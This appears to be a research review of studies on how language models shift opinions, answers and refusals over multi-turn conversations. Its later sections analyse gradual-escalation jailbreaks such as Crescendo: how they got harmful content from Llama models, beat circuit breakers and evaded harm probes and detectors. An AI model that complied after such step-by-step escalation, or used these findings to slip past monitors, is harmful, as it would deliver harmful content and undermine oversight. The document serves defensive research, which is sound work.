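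In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models discuss moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, and compared each model's answers before and after. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 27.2%.

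Most of the change in stated views came early in the ten rounds. The experiment had no condition in which a model received all ten rounds' arguments in one message, so it can't show that spreading them out helped. Geng and colleagues found that models could change their views without any back-and-forth. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of survey questions, and the other five models did so on 6.7% to 18.4%.

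The reading experiment also makes it doubtful that views change through a chain of arguments, each building on the last. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. For conservative texts, Grok 4's rate of change was 90% with the full text and between 83% and 90% with sentences missing. The general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than any particular argument, at least for that model.

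*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the effects of repeated small steps soon faded. When two models discussed a topic, their opinions usually shifted most in the first round and only marginally afterward. They tended to settle near a particular position for each topic, often the one the model gave when asked without any assigned opinion. A user trying to lead a model away from that position might therefore have to overcome a pull back toward it, in which case adding up the steps, as in the example above, would overstate how far the model moves.

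### Questions with a correct answer

Wang and Koch repeated their distance test with 17 factual questions and four of the models, and did not find the same pattern. Three models showed no significant effect of distance, including Qwen-3.7-Max, which did not move at all. GPT-5.4-mini showed an effect in the opposite direction. Wang and Koch take this as a sign that the latitude of acceptance is specific to moral judgements. That may be right, but they had kept only questions on which all four models already strongly favoured the correct answer. The models hardly moved at any distance, so there was little movement for distance to reduce.

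Models can give up correct answers on harder questions. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested nine older models on multiple-choice questions from professional fields such as law and medicine. When a model answered correctly, they told it in three successive turns that a particular wrong answer was right, usually with a supporting argument. On average, the models abandoned 79% of their correct answers. GPT-4o, which had barely moved on Wang and Koch's factual questions, abandoned 51%.

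Each of the three messages was a large step, since it asserted the whole wrong answer. The first had the most effect, and later ones added less. Repeating the wrong answer with no argument changed 32% of correct answers from the two OpenAI models tested, across knowledge and safety questions, compared with 41% for the most effective kind of argument. So a model can give up a correct answer without being led away from it gradually. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a series of half-truths would have worked better.

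### From stated opinions to refused requests

It is easier to get a partial change of opinion from a model than partial compliance with a request it refuses. A model that moves from 2 to 3 on a seven-point scale has changed its stated view, although it still prefers the same option. If a model moves a similar distance toward granting a request, it may still refuse every time.

A model's stated views and its actions can also change by different amounts. Geng and colleagues asked models for their views and also gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a view, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. After persuasion with facts, GPT-5's stated views changed in 72.7% of cases and its actions in 43.3%. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its views (37.8% and 27.2%). Longer conversations had a larger effect on actions, which kept changing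 over the ten rounds after stated views had mostly settled. This is the best evidence here that more turns can affect what a model does. However, the models were choosing between options, which is different from granting a request they had refused.

Discussion can also make a model more cautious. Geng and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 often refused the safety questions and tended to persuade the other model that they might be harmful. A measure that counts every change of view would include these shifts toward refusal.

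Safety training seems to make some answers harder to change. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the nine models gave up 52% of their correct answers to safety questions, compared with 79% for knowledge questions, and GPT-4o gave up only 12%. But the models were choosing the safe answer from a list, not deciding whether to carry out a request. Jordan's experiments also give reason for caution, because the gains several models showed on opinion questions did not carry over to benchmark requests.

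In the Wharton studies, one smaller request raised compliance so much that more steps could have added little or nothing. A better test of gradual escalation would use target requests that models still refuse after one smaller request. Researchers could precede the same target request with either several requests of increasing size or the same number of requests that all stay small. Higher compliance after the increasing series would show that escalation helps, beyond the effect of having granted several requests.

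## Do a model's own earlier answers pull its later ones?

When a model grants a larger request after a smaller one, the usual explanation is that it stays consistent after complying once. Psychologists explain the same behavior in people this way. A model has only the transcript to go on, so in its case the explanation must mean that its own earlier answer pulls its next one toward compliance or refusal, an effect called self-commitment.

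Several experiments have measured this pull using opinions, moral judgements and factual questions. None tested refusals, so they can show whether the pull exists and how it behaves, but not how much it contributes when a model does something it would otherwise refuse to do.

### Changing one word of the conversation

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured self-commitment in 22 open-weight models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral). The models ranged from 0.5 to 73 billion weights.

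The questions covered 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each category. Pairing each question about an item with every other question about it, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

Each conversation began with an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, using only the word Yes or No. Armstrong then asked a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and inserted an answer as if the model had written it, Yes in one version of the conversation and No in the other. Both versions continued with the same new question about chess, such as whether it is physically demanding. Only the inserted word differed between the versions, so any difference in the model's response had to come from it.

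The measure of this difference uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Log-odds are 0 when the two answers are equally likely, positive when Yes is more likely and negative when No is. Armstrong calls the difference the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of Yes after a Yes − log-odds of Yes after a No

Suppose a model has an 80% probability of saying that chess is physically demanding after a Yes and a 50% probability after a No. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the coupling is 1.39. If the two probabilities were swapped, the coupling would be −1.39, meaning that a Yes made another Yes less likely.

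How much a coupling changes a probability depends on the starting probability. A coupling of 1.39 multiplies the odds of Yes by four, which raises a probability of 50% to 80% but one of 96% only to 99%. In about two thirds of the pairs, chat-trained models gave their answer a probability of at least 99% when asked the later question by itself, so even a large coupling often left the answer unchanged. The average change in the probability of Yes, ignoring direction, was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models. It was 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models.

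### Removing one direction from the activations

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each word, called activations. A direction is a pattern of change that raises some of these numbers and lowers others in fixed proportions. A model can represent a property by how far its activations lie along one direction, much as a point on a map has a distance north that doesn't depend on how far east it is.

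For each question, Armstrong subtracted the model's activations at an inserted No from those at an inserted Yes to get the question's commitment direction. When two questions had similar commitment directions, a Yes to one tended to make a Yes to the other more likely. The rank correlation between the similarity of the directions and this coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, and from 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's activations before it answered.

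Armstrong then averaged the commitment directions over many questions to get one shared direction for each model. Armstrong removed this direction by resetting the activations along it to their usual value for ordinary text throughout a band of layers, changing nothing else. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the example above, the coupling would shrink from 1.39 to about 0.24 or less, so a model that gave Yes a probability of 50% after a No would give it at most about 56% after a Yes, instead of 80%.

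The effect of removal was specific to this direction. In the models with chat training, removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106% of the coupling. Armstrong also measured the results on items not used to calculate the shared direction, so the method wasn't just fitted to particular questions.

In at least three of the 19 models with chat training, the direction carries some of the model's general leaning toward yes or no, as well as a record of a promise. Even the gentlest form of removal reversed between 22% and 40% of these models' answers to questions asked alone, where there was no earlier answer to be consistent with. The other 16 models kept at least 90% of their answers.

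### When a Yes makes another Yes less likely

In the survey setting, most couplings were negative in 15 of the 19 models with chat training. Nearly all couplings would be positive if an earlier Yes simply pushed a model toward agreement. The share of positive couplings ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another.

A consistent person would also produce some negative couplings, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable as well. But other pairs ask about qualities that usually go together. Five of the six questions about social groups ask whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected and concerned for the public good. Pairs drawn from those five make up about a sixth of all pairs, so a consistent respondent should have positive couplings in at least that many. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release of a small Qwen model, had them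 in only 12% of pairs. In some cases, saying that most members of a group are honest almost certainly made the model less likely to say that they are competent.

Training appears to change how models respond to their earlier answers. Armstrong compared three base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that had also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to act as an assistant. In conversations where the inserted answer was No, Armstrong shifted the activations a fixed distance toward Yes along the shared direction and recorded which way the model's next answer moved. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer moved toward No instead.

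| Model | Positive couplings, base model | Positive couplings, after tuning | Opposite response, base model | Opposite response, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B, later release | 74% | 12% | 0% | 96% |

The last two rows start from the same base model, so the difference between 14% and 96% must come from what the developers did afterwards, rather than from the model's size or the text it was first trained on. Three base models are too few to show that tuning usually has this effect, but the change went in the same direction in every comparison.

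The instruction at the start of the conversation can also reverse the effect. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, its share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. Armstrong traced the change to the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The ten heads that had contributed most to the coupling under the survey instruction now had the opposite effect.

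Five other models did not reverse like this, and largely the same heads mattered under both instructions. But the share of positive couplings under the assistant instruction, which is closer to ordinary use, ranged from 33% to 81% across the six models. An earlier answer clearly affects later ones, but a yes doesn't always make another yes more likely. That makes it less surprising that the same opening raised compliance in some of Jordan's models and lowered it in others, although Armstrong's survey questions can't explain those results.

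### Answers the model never gave

Wang and Koch used their 78 moral dilemmas to test whether it matters that the earlier answer is the model's own. For each dilemma, they picked a position on the seven-point scale other than the model's most likely answer. They then presented it as the model's own previous answer, which it was not, or as the user's answer, another AI's answer, or something that some people think. In another condition, they told the model to consider the position without attributing it to anyone. They counted the model as adopting the position if it then gave that position a higher probability than its original answer.

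| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | "Some people think" | Told to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 44% | 17% | 29% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 36% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 47% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 30% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 13% | 14% | 28% | 73% |
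| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 6% | 54% |

GPT-4o adopted the position 90% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer, compared with 29% when it was presented as something some people think. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 showed a similar gap. The supposed earlier answer had much less effect on the other five models, and telling them to consider the position worked far better. Phi-4 was more likely to adopt a view attributed to "some people" than one described as its own.

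Wang and Koch see this as a difference between older and newer models. But they count Phi-4 as newer in this experiment and older in their experiment on distance, so age is a rough guide at best. The newer models may also be harder to mislead, rather than less influenced by their own earlier answers. The prompt only claimed that the model had given the earlier answer, and a model that gives little weight to such a false claim might still be influenced by an answer it had actually written.

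In the main experiment, the prompt read "Note that your previous answer was", followed by the position. A further test on 20 dilemmas varied this wording. GPT-4o adopted the position in 81% of trials with both "note that" and "your", 24% with only "your", 13% with only "note that", and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough, while the wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Wang and Koch conclude from the combined results that "your" causes the effect. For GPT-4o, though, "your" had a much larger effect when combined with "note that".

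When Wang and Koch argued for the model's original answer, seven of the eight models still favoured the planted position in 26% to 47% of the trials in which they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. The way the position was first presented had no detectable effect on whether the model still favoured it. But the counterargument prompt also repeated the planted position, so these figures don't show that a model would keep defending it without a reminder.

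### Answers the model did give

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used the model's own answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". Some prompts added advice presented as coming from another model, whose accuracy was stated.

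Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When Gemma received advice that contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias toward a visible first answer.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer 31.3% of the time when its original answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. This is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence, because Gemma's own earlier answer contained nothing it couldn't work out again, whereas another model's answer would at least have been a second opinion.

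Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was left in place, so it was still using the question. In another check, they made up cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before, which rules out the possibility that it arose only because the answer was in the prompt while the facts had to come from the model's weights.

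Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pull in much newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had done something wrong. Huang and Zhang sometimes inserted the verdict that a model rarely gave, then asked it to judge again. They compared how often the model switched back with how often it would have if it had ignored the inserted verdict.

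Suppose a model calls an action acceptable 80% of the time. If an inserted verdict of "wrong" had no influence, the model would still switch to "acceptable" 80% of the time. On average, a bare verdict cut the switching rate to 53% of this no-influence rate, or about 42% of the time in this example. A verdict with reasons cut it to between 37% and 40% of the no-influence rate, or about 30% to 32% of the time.

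The reasons helped much less once a user disagreed, reducing the effect of the user's opinion by only 3.1 percentage points on average compared with a bare verdict. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument achieved much of the same reduction. When a request is made in steps, the user has no reason to dispute the model's earlier answer, so the results without disagreement are more relevant. But repeating a verdict is a much smaller step for a model than granting a new and larger request.

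### Following an example

A simpler explanation is that the model treats its earlier reply as an example to follow. Language models can learn a task from examples in the conversation without any change to their weights. If the input contains three English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will usually translate a fourth. An earlier request and its answer could likewise serve as an example of how the assistant in this transcript handles such requests. Armstrong similarly describes the model's earlier answer as playing the role of evidence from the context.

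If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on how closely the earlier exchange resembles the target request and grow with the number of such exchanges. It shouldn't matter much who wrote the replies. A refusal is an example too, so it should make further refusals more likely.

The evidence so far is mixed. In the Wharton studies, granting an easier request of the same kind raised compliance, whereas Jordan's factual warm-up usually lowered it. Both results are what one would expect if models follow the closest example. But Opus 5 complied more often after refusing something unrelated, when an example of refusal should have made it comply less often. An answer credited to another model also had no effect on Gemma, which suggests that it matters who wrote the earlier answer.

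The simplest version of the explanation, that an earlier Yes is just an example of saying Yes, fits Qwen3-0.6B well, since every coupling in that model was positive. It fails for most of Armstrong's other models. It also fits poorly with Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, in which a run of "I agree" replies had little effect on three of the five models unless the arguments concerned the question at hand.

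### Imitating people who follow through

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to be consistent from human writing. Training text contains countless examples of people following through on commitments, returning favours and deferring to experts, and models appear to learn these patterns. Developers then train the models on human feedback, which rewards polite and cooperative replies. Meincke and colleagues call this the most plausible explanation but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

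Imitation could explain why a model is pulled toward consistency, so it is compatible with self-commitment. People keep their own promises and not other people's, so a model that imitates them should be influenced more by its own earlier answers than by someone else's. To that extent, Kumaran and colleagues' results support both accounts.

If the pull comes from imitation, it should already exist in base models, which have learned only from text, and it should vary with the character the model is playing. Armstrong's results fit both predictions. Couplings were mostly positive in all three base models, and changing the role from survey respondent to assistant reversed them in one tuned model. The results are weak evidence against the idea that feedback training makes models more consistent. If it did, positive couplings should have become more common after tuning, but they became less common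 in every comparison. The evidence is weak because a one-word survey answer gives a model little chance to be cooperative.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried to separate humanlike consistency from the influence of earlier text. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. If the essay mattered only as text in the conversation, the ratings should shift equally whether or not the model had supposedly chosen which side to argue. Dissonance theory predicts that people's views shift further when they have a choice, so GPT-4o's ratings should do the same if it behaves as the theory says people do.

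In the choice condition, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was free to write either essay, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other condition, they told it which to write. The average ratings after positive and negative essays were 2.32 standard deviations apart with a choice and 1.76 apart without one. So about three quarters of the gap appeared without a choice, and the wording about choice added the rest. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain the increase.

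Lehr and colleagues interpret the extra shift as an analogue of a humanlike self, but imitation seems a simpler explanation. For decades, psychologists had reported that freedom to refuse affects people's attitudes in the standard dissonance experiment, and GPT-4o was probably trained on many of those reports. The 39-laboratory replication, the largest test of the experiment, found no significant difference, so in this respect GPT-4o's behaviour is closer to textbook descriptions of people than to the replication's results.

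### From answers to refused requests

Armstrong's method could help show whether self-commitment explains any of the Wharton result. Researchers would need an open-weight model that grants a request more often after granting a smaller one. They could remove the shared direction, then repeat both the direct and the stepwise requests. If most of the gain from asking in steps vanished, self-commitment would be a likely cause. If the gain stayed, the model must be responding to something else in the earlier exchange.

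An important control would be to make the request directly, with no earlier answer in the conversation. Earlier research found that a single direction also governs refusal in chat models, and Armstrong did not test whether it overlaps with the commitment direction. If it does, removing the commitment direction could change how often the model refuses even without an earlier answer.

Researchers could test for self-commitment without access to activations by attributing the earlier reply to another model. If self-commitment explains the gain, the gain should then shrink, as the bias did in Gemma. It may not, because who wrote the earlier text seems to matter very little in conversations that build gradually toward a harmful request.

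## Does a gradual conversation make a harmful request look harmless to the model?

If no single message states the harmful request, a model may comply because it fails to recognise the request, rather than because it has been persuaded. Its earlier answers would then matter mainly because they make the next step look ordinary, rather than because the model tends to stay consistent with them.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined a model's activations for signs that a gradual conversation makes a harmful request look harmless. They studied Crescendo, a type of conversation in which the user starts with innocuous questions and moves step by step toward harmful content. These conversations got harmful content from two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model from 2024.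 Both versions refused when asked for the same content directly.

### The same reply with more or less history

The team first built probes from single exchanges, each with one request and one reply. It ran 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges through each version and recorded the activations at every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. It then trained the probes to tell from those activations whether a token came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. On tokens held back for testing, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for one version and 99.9% for the other.

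Those figures probably overstate how well the probes work. The team describes splitting the training and test data by word rather than by reply, so words from the same reply could appear in both. The probes' training data also included no conversations with more than one turn.

The team then took five gradual conversations that had succeeded and kept the final, harmful reply fixed. The model read that reply after only the last user message, then with one earlier turn added, and so on up to the whole conversation. For each version of the history, the team calculated:

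harm score = words of the final reply that the probe labels harmful ÷ all words of the final reply

The reply was the same every time, so only the earlier text could change the probe's harmfulness score. In both versions of the model, the score tended to fall as the history grew, with most of the drop usually coming after the first added turn. One of the five conversations was an exception, perhaps because its subject was unlike the probe's harmful training examples. With the whole conversation included, the probe rated the replies as more harmless than harmful. When the team replaced the history with an explicit request for the harmful content, the score for the same reply rose sharply.

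Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message lacks an obviously harmful context, so the model's activations stay close to those for harmless text and the model answers. On this account, the conversation contains everything needed for the harmful reply by the last turn, but the activations still look harmless, so nothing triggers a refusal.

The experiment did not test an openly harmful request and reply after several turns of harmless chat, which would be an important control. If the score fell there too, the probe would be reacting to the extra text. The score dropped sharply at the first added turn, as one would expect from a probe trained only on single exchanges.

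### Who wrote the earlier replies, and what they said

Two further tests help show whether the model complies because it fails to recognize the harm or because it is sticking to its own earlier replies. In one, the team put the whole exchange, except the final reply, into a single user message, so the model's earlier replies appeared as part of what the user had sent. The harm scores were nearly identical to those for the real conversation. The model still usually produced the harmful content, although it refused in one of the five cases.

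This result is compatible with the idea that the model treats earlier exchanges as examples to follow, because the examples remain in the text whoever wrote them. It counts against the idea that earlier answers influence the model because it gave them itself. Kumaran and colleagues found that kind of influence in Gemma, but it disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

In the other test, the team hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final one, but left the user's messages visible. In some conversations the harm score rose, so the earlier replies had helped to make the final one look harmless. In others the score barely changed, and the team suspects that the user's messages had most of the influence there. However, if the model could see the earlier replies when it processed the user's later messages, those messages could still have carried some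 of the replies' content. A small change in the score is therefore weak evidence that the replies didn't matter.

### The gap in protection

One of the two versions of Llama had an extra defence called circuit breakers. The defence's developers trained the model further so that harmful text would produce very different activations from before, which should interrupt a harmful reply. Harmless text would be processed much as usual. In their tests, single-turn attacks of kinds not used in that training succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues had a program conduct gradual conversations with this version, and 54.2% succeeded.

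The two rates come from different papers, with different harmful goals and scoring. The program could also use up to ten turns and back up to ten times, the kind of generous limits that Zhang and colleagues warn about. The judge model's verdicts on what counted as success didn't always match the team's, so the team carried out the five closely studied conversations by hand.

Comparing the two versions of Llama is fairer, since both faced the same program. Without circuit breakers, the attack succeeded in 64.2% of conversations. The defence lowered that rate by 10 percentage points, a small improvement for a method that stopped nearly all single-turn attacks. The effect also varied a lot across the ten goals. The rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another, although these figures are rough because each goal had at most 20 attempts.

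Retries don't fully explain the gap between conversations and single messages. *MultiBreak* (2026), a large set of multi-turn test conversations, compares only first-attempt success rates and still finds that conversations expose more failures than single messages with the same harmful aims.

Probes for detecting misuse have a similar weakness. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested ways of detecting harmful cybersecurity requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The multi-turn attacks in the study began with harmless or ambiguous messages and ended with openly malicious ones. The probes' training data included such conversations.

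| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average over all words | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Simple probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| The probe the team selected | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The methods in the first two rows use the same kind of probe but combine its scores for individual words differently. Averaging over a whole conversation lets many harmless words outweigh a few suspicious ones. Taking the highest running average avoids this, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations, all of which were about cybersecurity. A detector can therefore miss an attack even when the model's activations contain a sign of harm. However, averaging over a long conversation can't explain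 Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, because their score covered only the final reply.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. GPT-OSS, as described earlier, encodes harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same separation in older Llama and Qwen models by reading activations at two points in the input. At the last word of the user's request, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the formatting markers between the request and the reply, the activations depended on whether the model was about to refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong.

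To test whether these signals affect what a model does, the team added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". When the team pushed its activations in the direction associated with harm, it answered "Certainly" instead. When they pushed toward refusal, it generally still answered "No".

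The first result is convincing because "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal begins. The second is less convincing because models also use "No" to refuse, so a push toward refusal could produce it regardless of the model's assessment of harm.

Jailbreaks can suppress the harm signal, the refusal signal, or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three kinds of jailbreak, none of them a gradual conversation, in small Llama and Qwen models. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as computer code suppressed both. The harm signal returned when the model was already committed to answering and was writing the harmful reply. It returned strongly after the persona and the rewording, and more weakly after the code.

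If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right, gradual conversations are different because the harm signal stays low even in the reply. But Chua and colleagues measured the signal at the point in the reply where it was strongest for each kind of attack, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues counted the share of all words that looked harmful. A reply with a few words that carry a strong harm signal and many neutral ones would look harmful by the first measure and mostly harmless by the second.

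### Later studies disagree

Five conversations with two versions of one small model are a narrow basis for a general explanation. Two studies from September 2026 used many more conversations, although their models were also small and dated from 2024. Their results support different answers.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) conclude in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that multi-turn attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with three automated methods of building a conversation, including Crescendo. They measured how well the model's harm signal separated harmful conversations from harmless ones using the AUC, the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC generally rose from early turns to late ones, and it was highest when the model could see the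 whole conversation. The harm signal was only weakly related to the signal that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a rough stand-in for refusal.

This result and Microsoft's could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Husieva and Alvarez read the activations at the end of the user's message, before any reply. For their strongest results, they also derived the harm signal from multi-turn conversations, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues used probes built from single exchanges. A model might represent harm in a long conversation in a way that only a probe built from such conversations picks up. The low harm scores would then show that single-turn probes, and defences like circuit breakers, don't carry over to conversations, not that the model failed to recognise the harm.

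Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the AUC may rise simply because later messages are more explicit. Programs generated both the harmful and the harmless conversations, and the two sets may differ in style as well as harmfulness, which could also affect the AUC. The study is correlational, so it can't show whether the harm signal affects what the model does next.

A detector of harmful conversations can perform very differently depending on which harmless conversations it is tested against. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) test a detector that calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it more likely to begin its answer with "Sure", and compares that change with the one typical of harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it separated human-written multi-turn attacks from artificial harmless chats with an AUC of 0.98, but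 from real users' chats with an AUC of 0.76.

For 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the detector's AUC was 0.50 when it read one user message at a time and 0.31 when it read three together. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored the attacks as less harmful than ordinary chats. This supports the idea that the user's messages in a gradual conversation give a model little to recognise as harmful, but the detector did not read the model's replies, where the harmful content appears.

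More context didn't always weaken the signal, either. With the human-written attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC was 0.56 for single messages and 0.59 for all the user's messages together, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Can the meaning of a probe change?

All these comparisons assume that a probe measures the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a reason to doubt this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual answers from false ones, then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to make increasingly strange claims, for example about the spiritual power of chakras. On questions about the conversation's subject, the probe's readings reversed, so that it classified false answers as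 factual and vice versa. Its readings for basic science questions hardly changed.

Gemma's accuracy on the questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to 0%, so the reversal wasn't just a fault in the probe. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its representations to the role the conversation gives it. In a scripted argument between two models, the probe's readings switched depending on which side was speaking. They shifted much less after a science-fiction story presented as the model's own writing, where the pretence was explicit.

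This suggests a possibility between persuasion and failed recognition for harmful requests. A conversation might cast the model in a role, such as a historian explaining a subject, and the model's representation of what counts as harmful might adapt to that role. The evidence is indirect because Lampinen and colleagues mostly studied factuality, and a probe for ethics reversed only in a simple test where the user had told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth.

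A probe may also work for some harmful subjects and not for others. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the direction associated with harm can vary across risk categories, while the direction for refusal is more consistent. That may be why one of the five Microsoft conversations differed from the others.

Research on probes has been slow to address conversations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), a study of how well probes detect unfamiliar kinds of malicious input, calls its extension to multi-turn input "a conjecture, not a result".

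Researchers could run a stronger test by using the steering method of Zhao and colleagues to strengthen the harm signal near the end of a gradual conversation, without changing the text. If the model then refused, but an equally large push in a random direction had no effect, a likely cause of its earlier compliance would be that it had failed to recognise the harm. If it still complied, the more likely problem would be that recognising harm did not lead it to refuse.

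### When any task arrives in pieces

Models also do worse on harmless tasks when the instructions arrive over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising, and split each into small pieces. Fifteen models received the instructions either whole or in pieces, with at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, and every model did worse on every task.

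Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The team ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores on good runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. In a smaller test with two OpenAI models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

Refusals could become less reliable in the same way. If a model has to combine several messages to work out what the user wants, it may sometimes get this wrong, just as it sometimes overlooks a condition in an arithmetic problem. That would look like a failure to recognize harm, but the cause would not be specific to harmful requests.

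The two teams' single-message tests gave different results, which is some evidence against the idea that spreading a request over several turns hides its harm from the model. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces of an instruction into one message, the models scored 95.1% as well as they had with the original instruction. In the other team's test, putting the conversation into one message barely changed Llama's harm score, though it should have raised the score if the turns had been hiding the harm.

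However, the two teams combined the messages differently. Laban and colleagues listed only what the user had said, while the Microsoft team also included the model's earlier replies. Those replies may be part of the problem, since Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early and then rely too heavily on their own mistaken attempts. Repeating all the user's information at the end of a conversation helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the information came in pieces, 76.6 with the repetition at the end, and 93.0 when it received the original instruction at the start. So earlier text can keep causing errors even when the last message is complete. A closer comparison would give Llama a list of only the user's messages from a gradual conversation and check whether the harm score rose.

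General unreliability is a poor explanation for the two-step results in the Wharton studies. GPT-4o mini complied in all 1,000 conversations after granting a smaller request, and a model that had only become less reliable should have refused at least some of the time. The final message also contained the whole request, so the model didn't have to combine instructions from several messages. The models in Laban and colleagues' experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at handling instructions split across messages.

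It is also less plausible that the model fails to recognise harm when the target request is openly harmful. Researchers could test this with such a request that a model grants more often after a smaller one. They would measure the harm and refusal signals at the end of the harmful request, with and without the earlier turn. If the earlier turn weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal unchanged, the model would have recognised the harm and complied anyway.

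## Is this the same thing that happens when people are manipulated step by step?

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access or information that they ought to refuse. A caller may pose as a bank employee to get a card number, or a visitor may talk someone into lending an office key. Because the target has good reason to refuse, social engineering is a closer comparison for jailbreaks than most foot-in-the-door experiments, in which researchers asked people for harmless favours such as answering a survey.

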